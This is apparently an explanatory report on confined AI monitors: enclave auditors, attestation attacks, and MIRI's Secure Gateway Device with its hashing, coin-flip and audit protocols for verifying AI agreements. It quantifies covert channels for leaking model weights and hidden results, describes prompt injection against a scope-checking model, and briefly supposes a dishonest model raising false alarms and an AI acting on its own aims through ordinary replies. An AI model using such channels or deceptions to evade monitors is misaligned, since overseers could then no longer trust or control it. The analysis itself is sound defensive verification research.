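In the example that comes with the software, the company may ask only what share of a user's conversations concern work. The enclave returns the totals and withholds any that cover too few conversations. Other Plans can limit the answer to a single bit. This limit is the strongest protection in the design because it holds whatever the language model does. But it applies to each run separately, so the Plan also has to limit the number of runs, since twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one conversation among a million.

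The check on the scope is weaker because, in the published example, a language model compares the company's question with the monitoring policy, and the company could try to word a forbidden question to get past it. The claim that the enclave never evaluates questions outside the scope is only as reliable as this model. Both sides can inspect the model because it is open source, but that also lets either side practise an attack on its own copy. *Auditor in a box* suggests that the enclave choose at random among several models, or that each side add its own secret filter to detect prompt injection. Such a filter would be a confined service in Lampson's sense, since one party would be running unexamined code on the other's data.

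A customer whom the monitor wrongly accuses can appeal, for example by proposing a second question whose answer would clear up the misunderstanding. To discourage customers from appealing until they succeed, the enclave publishes a record of each attempt, and a language model adds a summary of a few words to the successful ones. The summary could leak far more than the verdict, since five words chosen freely from a list of 1,000 can carry 5 × log₂ 1,000, or about 50 bits. Having the model choose from a fixed list of reasons would be safer.

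A reader's comment on *Auditor in a box* describes how a dishonest model could leak a company's secret by raising a false alarm if it finds that the company uses a certain training technique. Even if the company wins its appeal, the alarm has already revealed the secret. This is an example of the strategic confinement argument. The commenter suggests having five models from five countries vote on each verdict, so that at least three would have to conspire.

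The scheme also does not protect the conversations before they reach the enclave. The company encrypts them itself, so it could keep a readable copy and search that instead. *Auditor in a box* acknowledges that proving one approved check took place does not rule out others, and suggests regular visits by a human auditor. Another remedy is to run the AI service itself in enclaves, so that the company never sees the conversations. Gloria Z writes that Apple, WhatsApp and Google already have products designed this way.

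A prototype of the auditor runs example Plans in a real enclave. It shows that the steps work together, but it is not secure, since anybody can log in as either party and see both sides' data. No hostile party has tested it. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype built for a related purpose. Its enclave runs safety tests on a company's AI model without showing the model to the auditor or the test questions to the company.

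### One principal made of two parties

When a monitor needs two signatures, the two signing parties together can count as its principal, as with the toy monitor. The monitor therefore still fits the idea that a confined service works for one principal, and the no-command condition stays the same.

The no-leak condition has to be more specific here, because the two parties keep secrets from each other. "Nobody but the principal learns anything" would allow the monitor to tell the company everything, since the company is one of the two parties that make up the principal. The Plan therefore has to list separately what each party may learn and treat that party as an outsider for everything else.

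Joint authority also gives each party a veto. The customer can refuse to let the company look for a new kind of misuse, and the company can refuse to narrow the Plan if it turns out to reveal too much. An expiry date would force the parties to renegotiate, but would favour whichever of them preferred no monitoring.

Correcting a fault in the monitor's software changes its measurement, and the enclave's decryption key is available only to the software version that created it, running on the same chip. Unless the parties have agreed beforehand how to transfer the key, a software repair or a broken chip would make the stored conversations unreadable.

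Two signatures protect the rules but not the monitor's inputs or its power supply. The company can switch the machine off without the customer's consent, or give it false records. The commenter on *Auditor in a box* therefore objects to letting each party submit its own data, and would prefer the enclave to query the data centre directly. With more than two parties, a voting rule can reduce deadlocks, as with Guillotine's seven administrators. But the fewer votes a change requires, the fewer people an outsider has to corrupt to give the monitor orders.

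### What attestation rests on

Attestation has two practical advantages over physical separation. It is cheap, since several cloud companies already rent out confidential virtual machines. It also allows frequent remote checks: a million customers can each check an enclave's software whenever they connect, whereas somebody has to visit a data diode to inspect it. Gloria Z adds that commercial demand for private AI services gives companies a reason to improve the technology without a treaty forcing them to.

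In return, the user has to trust the chip maker. Whoever controls the maker's keys can sign a false statement about what software a chip is running, even if the chip does not exist. Few outsiders can check how a company designs and manufactures its processors, and Gloria Z considers this the biggest obstacle to using enclaves in AI agreements.

The machine's owner is also a danger, because enclaves offer little protection against someone with physical access. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms that researchers broke the secrecy of data in its confidential virtual machines by attaching equipment to the memory. AMD plans no fix, because it never designed the machines to resist physical attacks. SC Media reports that Intel takes the same position, and that the researchers used cheap parts and also obtained keys for signing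 attestations. With such a key, the owner of a data centre could run an altered monitor and still produce a valid attestation that it was the agreed one. Both conditions would then fail together without the principal noticing.

Some attacks don't require opening the machine. *TDXRay* studies what a host can learn by watching an enclave's memory accesses. AMD responded that its technology doesn't promise to prevent such side channels either. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes a flaw that let a dishonest cloud host forge attestations. The researchers say AMD has released fixes. A verifier therefore has to check which firmware version a chip is running and stop trusting older versions as soon as someone finds a flaw in them.

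Huang, Kao and colleagues (2026) point out that even a genuine attestation describes the software at the moment it starts, and does not reveal whether an attacker has corrupted the program since. They propose recording everything that outside inputs write into the program's memory. The measurement can also leave out something important. If the toy monitor reads its limit of 100 chips from a settings file outside the measurement, the data centre can raise the limit to 500 without changing the attestation. Gloria Z reports that an audit of WhatsApp's design found many weaknesses of this general kind. If the monitor contains a language model, attestation can show which model and which instructions it uses, but not that its verdicts are right.

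An attested monitor also does not show what the rest of the data centre is doing. The owner can run a second, unmonitored virtual machine beside it. Gloria Z considers a data centre with 10,000 processors, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, whose owner hides 1% of its work. The hidden part performs 10¹⁷ operations per second. At that rate, it would take 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, to reach 10²⁴ operations, a limit that MIRI has proposed for a treaty.

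*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes combining attestation with physical protection to address several of these problems. Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a second processor of open design. All data entering or leaving the chip would have to pass through this processor, so an unmonitored virtual machine could not bypass it. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the secret keys. The chip's owner, or a group of states voting together, could set the rules. The proposed system has not yet been built, however, and the enclosure would have to withstand attack by a government with plenty of time and the chip in its own laboratory.

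The choice between attestation and physical separation therefore depends mainly on who has the machine. An enclave is a reasonable safeguard for a customer who worries about a curious employee at a cloud company, since the company has locks, cameras and a reputation to protect. It is a weak safeguard for a government whose monitor sits in the data centre of a rival, who may also have influence over the chip maker. The two methods can be combined by running the monitor in an enclave and sending its verdict out through a separate gate and a data diode. A data centre that breaks the enclave then still gets only one bit an hour through that route, although it could choose the verdict. MIRI goes further and avoids relying on any digital component that both sides would have to trust.

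## A monitor inside a rival's data centre

When two rival governments agree to limit what they do with AI, the verifier's monitor has to be inside the prover's data centre, because the prover will not let its records leave the building. The monitor has to keep those records secret from the verifier. It must also not follow instructions from the prover, even though the prover owns the building, controls the electricity and supplies every record the monitor reads.

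In 2026, Naci Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, worked on two designs for a monitor inside a rival's data centre. The first, proposed with colleagues, is the Secure Gateway Device, which would fingerprint the data centre's outside traffic. The second, described in MIRI's system overview, adds a sealed room inside the data centre, where computers belonging to both sides would examine a random sample of the records.

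### Why neither side accepts the other's chip

A single chip that both sides trusted could read the records, apply the agreed rule and release only the verdict. But the chip's maker could have hidden something in it. MIRI makes the worst-case assumption that each government colludes with all the companies in its country, so neither side could trust a chip made in the other's country.

Opening the chip to inspect it may not reveal sabotage. Researchers have sabotaged a chip by changing only its doping, the traces of other elements that determine how silicon conducts. They added no circuits and left the layout unchanged, so the sabotage was nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. A reader of MIRI's draft objected that statistical tests of the chip's output would have exposed this attack, but a test for one known attack does not rule out others. Cankaya and colleagues cite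 a 2026 survey of ways to check how a chip was designed and made, which found no single technique sufficient against a highly capable adversary.

Nuclear arms control researchers have faced the same problem. According to MIRI, they tried for three decades to build electronics that two rivals could both trust, and failed with anything more complex than extremely minimal chips. One of their systems, CIVET, analyses sensor readings from a nuclear warhead on simple hardware that both sides can inspect, and shows the inspectors only "go" or "no go". Its output is as limited as the toy monitor's, but a warhead's readings are much easier to judge than the work of an AI data centre.

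Cankaya's designs avoid the shared chip. Each side brings its own chips, trusts only those, and watches everything the other side's chips send. Cankaya, in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, calls this "watching the watchers". The method depends on optical splitters, which copy the signal in a fibre. The simplest kind is two glass fibres fused together so that some of the light in one passes into the other. A splitter contains no transistors or software, and an inspector can check it under a microscope. In case that is not enough, MIRI suggests making splitters easy to swap, so that either side can demand one at any moment and take it to a laboratory.

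### A cheat who must not get caught

Lampson wanted confinement to hold against any program, whatever it tried. Cankaya's designs assume a covert adversary instead, meaning a party that is willing to cheat but only if it expects to escape detection. Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell developed this model for cryptography. As MIRI applies it, cheating does not pay when

probability of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain

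If getting caught would cost a government ten times what it could gain, any detection probability above 10% is enough to deter it. The verifier therefore does not have to examine every record. It can challenge the prover to account for a random sample, and the formula for inspecting randomly chosen racks applies again. If 0.1% of the records are false, the probability that 3,200 challenges include at least one of them is

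1 − (1 − 0.001)³²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96

If one record in 1,000 is false, a random sample of 1,000 records would include a false one 63% of the time, and a sample of 10,000 would almost always. These probabilities depend on the share of records that are false, so they are the same for a million records as for a trillion. Sampling is therefore weak against rare violations. If only 10 records in a billion are false, a sample of 3,200 has about a 0.003% chance of including one.

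Deterrence has other limits. MIRI notes that an attacker can rehearse in secret on a replica of the system and use only attacks that have proved reliable. A government that has already decided to leave the agreement may not mind getting caught. Deterrence also protects the verifier better than the prover, because a later audit may still find a false record, but the prover cannot take back a leaked secret.

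### How the gateway records a reply

Suppose a customer asks an AI model in the data centre a question. The reply passes through the Secure Gateway Device on its way out:

1. The reply leaves the servers as a stream of packets. Each has a header, which holds addresses and control information, and a payload, which holds the text.
2. A component called an active warden overwrites every header field that the sender could have filled in freely.
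3. The warden holds the packets for about 10 milliseconds and sends them on according to a fixed schedule.
4. A chip that the verifier trusts computes a hash of the payloads.
5. A transmitter that the prover trusts receives the hash and sends it on to the verifier.
6. Splitters give the prover a copy of everything the verifier receives, and give the verifier's chip a copy of what the prover's transmitter sent.
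7. Both sides store the hash and note when it arrived. The prover also stores the reply.

The prover has the reply, so it can compute the same hash and confirm that the verifier's chip sent nothing else. The prover's transmitter resends the hash with its own light and at a new time, which removes anything hidden in the timing or colour of the original signal. The verifier's chip then checks that the transmitter did not alter the hash. The device does not timestamp the hashes, because the last digits of a precise time could carry a message.

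A hash function turns data of any length into a short string, here of 256 bits. Changing one letter of the reply produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two replies with the same hash. Once the verifier has the hash, the prover is committed to that reply and cannot later present a different one as the original. The verifier cannot recover the text from the hash.

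The verifier can still guess a text, hash the guess and compare the two hashes. This is easy if each hash covers very little text. AI models produce text in tokens from a vocabulary of perhaps 200,000. If each hash covered a single token in a standard wrapper, the verifier could prepare all 200,000 hashes and read every reply. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one chip as fast as those that mine Bitcoin could try about 5 × 10²⁰ texts in a month. If about 1,000 tokens could plausibly follow each token, that covers every plausible sequence of almost seven tokens. They recommend hashing at least ten tokens together. The same chip would need more than 100 million years to try all 1,000¹⁰ = 10³⁰ plausible sequences of that length. Hashing more tokens together does not help if the reply is one of a few standard messages. Including unpredictable details in the hashed data, such as the time of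 the reply, would make such messages harder to guess.

### Random numbers that neither side chooses

The warden can fill some header fields, such as padding, with zeros, but others have to be unpredictable. For example, when two computers open a connection, they start numbering their data from a random value, and an outsider who could predict it might hijack the connection. Another field, the temporary port number, has about 28,000 possible values, so whoever chooses it freely could send almost 15 bits per connection. If either government supplied these numbers, it could hide messages in them.

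The two sides therefore produce the numbers with a coin-flip protocol:

1. Each side's device picks a random number and sends the other a hash of it.
2. Once both hashes have arrived, the devices reveal their numbers, and each checks the other's number against its hash.
3. They combine the numbers bit by bit, writing 0 where the two bits match and 1 where they differ.

For example, 0110 and 1011 give 1101. (Numbers used in practice have to be much longer, since anyone could identify a four-bit number by hashing all 16 possibilities.) Neither side can choose its number after seeing the other's, so the result is random as long as at least one of them picked at random. The side that reveals second could still refuse if it disliked the result, so the parties would have to count a refusal as a fault. The devices prepare the numbers in bulk, and the warden must use them in order. Both sides check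 this by watching the warden's output through splitters.

### How the two sides audit a reply

The verifier can challenge any hash, even months later. The audit takes place in the sealed room, which has no connections other than those the two sides monitor:

1. The verifier picks hashes at random and sends them into the room through a data diode.
2. The prover supplies the matching requests and replies, and the settings needed to repeat the computation.
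3. At least three computers receive identical copies. The prover trusts one, the verifier another and a third party the third, and they come from separate supply chains.
4. Each computer hashes the records and compares the result with the challenged hashes.
5. Each recomputes the reply from the request and checks that it is the same.
6. Each screens the record against the agreement, for example to see whether the prover used an approved model and whether the reply served a forbidden purpose.
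7. The computers compare their results. If they agree, the result goes to the verifier through another transmitter and set of splitters.

If nothing is wrong, the result can contain only the challenged hashes, which the verifier already has. Otherwise, it can identify the suspicious records by their hashes.

If the prover cannot produce a record that matches its hash, it has failed the challenge. If the recomputed reply differs, the prover may have given false settings or done different work, or the equipment may have malfunctioned. If the computers' results differ, no result leaves the room and an investigation begins. The prover's computer can therefore block a true alarm, but the verifier will notice.

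Recomputing a reply in reasonable time takes powerful AI processors, which are too complex for anyone to vouch for. MIRI therefore pairs each side's small, simple computer with a fast one that nobody has to trust. The small computer sends the fast one the request but not the prover's reply, then checks whether the fast computer's answer matches that reply. A compromised fast computer therefore cannot simply copy the expected answer unless it obtains the reply some other way.

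Some parts of this system are harder for the prover to steer than others. The chips that hash the traffic have fixed circuits and no software, and they never interpret the text, so a record containing "limit 500" cannot change what they do. The computers in the room have to be programmable because the rules will change, but the small computer can refuse any program unless both sides have signed it. The screening is the weak point. It may use language models to inspect records, many of which the prover writes, and MIRI lists these models' resistance to prompt injection as an open problem.

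### Recomputation as a form of masking

The two designs confine two things. They confine the data centre, so that the prover cannot secretly use it and get the results out. They also confine the monitor, so that the prover's secrets do not reach the verifier. Both kinds of confinement work by leaving a possible sender only one acceptable output:

| Output | Who might hide a message in it | What determines it | Who checks it |
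|---|---|---|---|
| Packet headers and timing | Prover | Fixed values, coin flips and a schedule | Both sides, immediately |
| AI's reply | Prover | The request, the model and the recorded settings | The computers in the room, later and only for a sample |
| Hash | Verifier | The reply | Prover, immediately |
| Result of the audit | Verifier | The records and the agreed rule | The other computers, before release |

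Recomputation therefore serves the same purpose as Lampson's masking. The possible sender still produces the output, but if only one value passes the check, the output can convey only the information in the correct value.

As with the toy monitor's verdicts, a check can prevent a leak only if it comes before the release. The result of an audit is checked before release. Replies are checked later, and only a sample of them, so that check can only deter the prover. Hashes are checked immediately, but a splitter shows the prover each hash when it is already on its way, so a dishonest chip could replace one hash with 256 bits of its own choice, enough for four 64-bit keys, before anyone noticed. The prover's transmitter could prevent this by holding each hash until the prover has recomputed it, provided that the verifier can see when a hash is missing.

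All of this requires an honest repetition to produce exactly the same reply. Engineers long doubted that this would happen with AI models, because computers round the results of additions, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it works from left to right, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. An AI processor splits sums among many small units, and the order of the additions depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests the processor handles at once.

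Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that the order is not random in common software for running language models. The same conditions produce the same reply, down to the last bit, unless the software lets several units update the same number in whichever order they finish. Somebody who knows the conditions can therefore repeat the computation exactly. They can do this on different hardware, using a program Cankaya wrote to imitate the rounding of several Nvidia processors. The prover has to record the type of processor, the exact model, the software versions, how it divided the work among processors and the number of requests in each batch. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment. The rounding errors are then evidence of which hardware and software produced the reply.

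### How much can still leave the data centre

If the audit accepts replies that match only approximately, the prover can choose among several acceptable replies and hide information in the choice. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this leak at 0.1 bits per token, based on earlier experiments with approximate checking. In a data centre with 200,000 processors, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, the leak would be

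200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40,000,000 bits per second

A one-terabyte model is 8 trillion bits, so copying it at 40 million bits per second would take about 2.3 days. With no check, each token could carry about 17 bits, and the copy would take about 20 minutes. Both figures are worst cases, in which every processor serves customers at full speed and the prover controls every reply. Even so, the slower rate is thousands of times higher than the leak rate considered tolerable in MIRI's survey of side channels, and this data passes through the monitored cable.

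The prover can also send information by faking breakdowns. Meta recorded about one unexpected failure per 50,000 processor-hours while training its Llama 3 model, a rate that would produce 96 failures a day across 200,000 processors. If a failure interrupts a reply of up to 8,000 tokens, the point of interruption can carry log₂ 8,000 ≈ 13 bits. Faked failures at the normal rate could therefore carry 96 × 13 = 1,248 bits a day, or about one kilobit.

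| Channel | Estimate before the remedy | Remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice among acceptable replies | 40 million bits per second | Recompute replies exactly, or add a little noise to hide differences in rounding | Close to nothing if every reply is repeatable |
| Number of packets sent | 19 bits per 10 milliseconds | Send a fixed number per connection | The opening and closing of connections |
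| Order of packets from different connections | Potentially very high | Let the warden set the order | The same |
| Faked breakdowns | About 1,000 bits per day | Investigate unusual failure rates, or add false breakdowns that look real | Signals hidden among ordinary failures |

At a kilobit a day, copying a model would take millions of years. But that rate is enough to leak the result of a hidden computation if the result is short. Identifying the best of 1,000 chip designs, for example, takes only 10 bits. This is the strategic confinement argument applied to the prover. Cankaya and colleagues recognise the problem and leave studying such computations to later work.

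The gateway also does not limit hidden messages going in. Nobody can recompute a customer's question, so the prover can send orders to its servers inside ordinary requests. The design therefore makes large results hard to get out but does not stop hidden work from starting. MIRI suggests adding memory challenges, in which a server must return randomly chosen parts of the data it is supposed to hold. Reading the server's own memory takes about 100 nanoseconds, while fetching the data from another server takes one or two microseconds. A verifier could also fill all of a server's memory with random data, which would erase anything hidden there. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has yet shown that a probe on the network can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

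### How much can reach the verifier

Like any monitor that holds short secrets, the sealed room needs stricter shielding than the data centre around it. MIRI considers this practical because the room may need only three racks of equipment.

One leak would remain even with perfect shielding. The verifier's computer can deliberately give a wrong result. The other computers will disagree and block the result, but the verifier will learn that a disagreement occurred, and MIRI counts this as one bit per deliberate fault. It proposes that the two sides agree on a limit for faults and investigate if there are more. The limit has to be very small, because which audit fails can also carry information. If the computer is allowed one fault in 1,023 separate audits, it can fail any one of them or none, which makes 1,024 possibilities, or 10 bits. Releasing a single combined result for all the audits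 would hide which one failed and reduce the leak to one bit.

MIRI's alternative would remove the verifier's computer from the room. A zero-knowledge proof lets the prover demonstrate a statement, such as "the approved model produced this reply", without revealing anything else about the model or the text. Such proofs require a lot of computation. One system took 803 seconds on a single processor to prove one pass of a model with 13 billion parameters over 2,048 tokens. But proving only a sample of replies makes the computation manageable. 100 processors, or 0.05% of a fleet of 200,000, could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all were valid, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the replies were false.

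Existing proof systems work with whole numbers and do not reproduce the rounding of AI processors, so their results can differ slightly from the original reply. Fitting Cankaya's imitation of the rounding into a proof is an unsolved problem. Such a proof also cannot establish whether a reply served a forbidden purpose unless someone first writes a program that decides that.

### What nobody has tested

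Nobody has built either system in full. Cankaya reports that the team tested the gateway only in a software simulation. Most of the gateway's parts exist. The German stock exchange, for example, uses 60 programmable devices to copy and time the traffic on its network. Researchers at Rice University built a fast active warden, though everyone who used it had to trust its operator. *If you can't trust, then verify*, a simplified account of the design, stresses at Cankaya's request that the design is a proposal and that many pieces still need extensive work.

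Both designs also need the site to be guarded, because the hashes no longer cover everything if the prover can bypass the gateway with a cable or radio link. MIRI has not yet specified how to install the equipment securely or supply the sealed room with power.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reached a similar judgement about technical verification in general in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They describe six largely independent layers: security features in the chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. They think states could probably get around the technical layers until substantial research has been done. The three layers that depend on people need less preparation, but nobody knows how effective they would be.

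### Objections and replies

Readers of MIRI's draft on the forum LessWrong raised several objections. One reader argued that exact recomputation is far too demanding, because a single unrepeatable component anywhere in the software would break it. Developers would have to freeze their software or retest it after every update. The reader predicted that monitored work would become slow and expensive, and that companies would move it to unmonitored machines.

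Cankaya replied that trained models already normally repeat their outputs exactly when they answer requests under fixed conditions. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, runs its V4 model this way, and developers want repeatable results anyway because they make training more stable. The critic accepted this for answering requests but not for training, where each step depends on the state left by the one before, so a verifier cannot easily check a few steps in isolation. Cankaya agreed that training is a different problem, and proposed to start by monitoring replies and to audit finished models until methods for verifying training are ready.

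The hardware looks affordable. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that the parts for monitoring all traffic in and out of a large data centre would cost $885,000, even with 100 times the expected traffic. That is about 0.01% of the $9.3 billion cost of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre. Optical taps on the connections between processors inside the building would cost more, roughly 0.2% to 1.5% of the data centre's cost. The prover would also have to store its records. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that disks for a year's replies from 100,000 processors would cost about €22.5 million, and expect more efficient storage to make this much cheaper. These figures exclude the cost of guards, audit rooms and repeating computations.

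Another reader pointed out that the system covers only data centres the verifier knows about. A government could build a secret one and break the agreement there. Cankaya agreed that this is a very important problem, but said it lies outside the design and is more political than technical. Baker and colleagues list finding hidden data centres as a separate goal of verification, and say whistleblowers and intelligence agencies can contribute to it.

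The objection about false alarms is harder to answer. The calculation for 3,200 challenges holds only if the audit recognises every violation and never flags an honest record. Suppose the inspectors wrongly flag one honest record in 1,000. An honest prover would then cause about 3 alarms, and one with 0.1% forbidden records would cause about 6. If the verifier accuses the prover whenever there are seven or more alarms, it catches the cheat only about 46% of the time, instead of the 96% expected from a perfect audit, and wrongly accuses an honest prover about 4% of the time. Ten times as many challenges would separate the two cases clearly, but they would take ten times as much computing, and the verifier still wouldn't know which alarms were real.

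One critic added that a cheat could exploit this by keeping its violations within the normal rate of false alarms until the verifier learned to ignore the alarms. MIRI's draft calls for tests to find the typical causes of false alarms, and for an agreed series of investigations that ends in a finding of either error or malice. It does not describe those investigations. The problem is smaller for exact rules, such as a list of approved models, because identifying a mismatch does not depend on an inspector's judgement.

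Another objection is that MIRI's threat model includes only two groups of people and omits the AI model itself. Deterrence assumes an adversary that cares about what happens after it is caught. An AI pursuing its own aims might not care, and it could act through ordinary replies. The gateway would hash those replies correctly, and recomputation would reproduce them exactly, confirming that an approved model had written them. Only the inspectors who read the text could raise an alarm.
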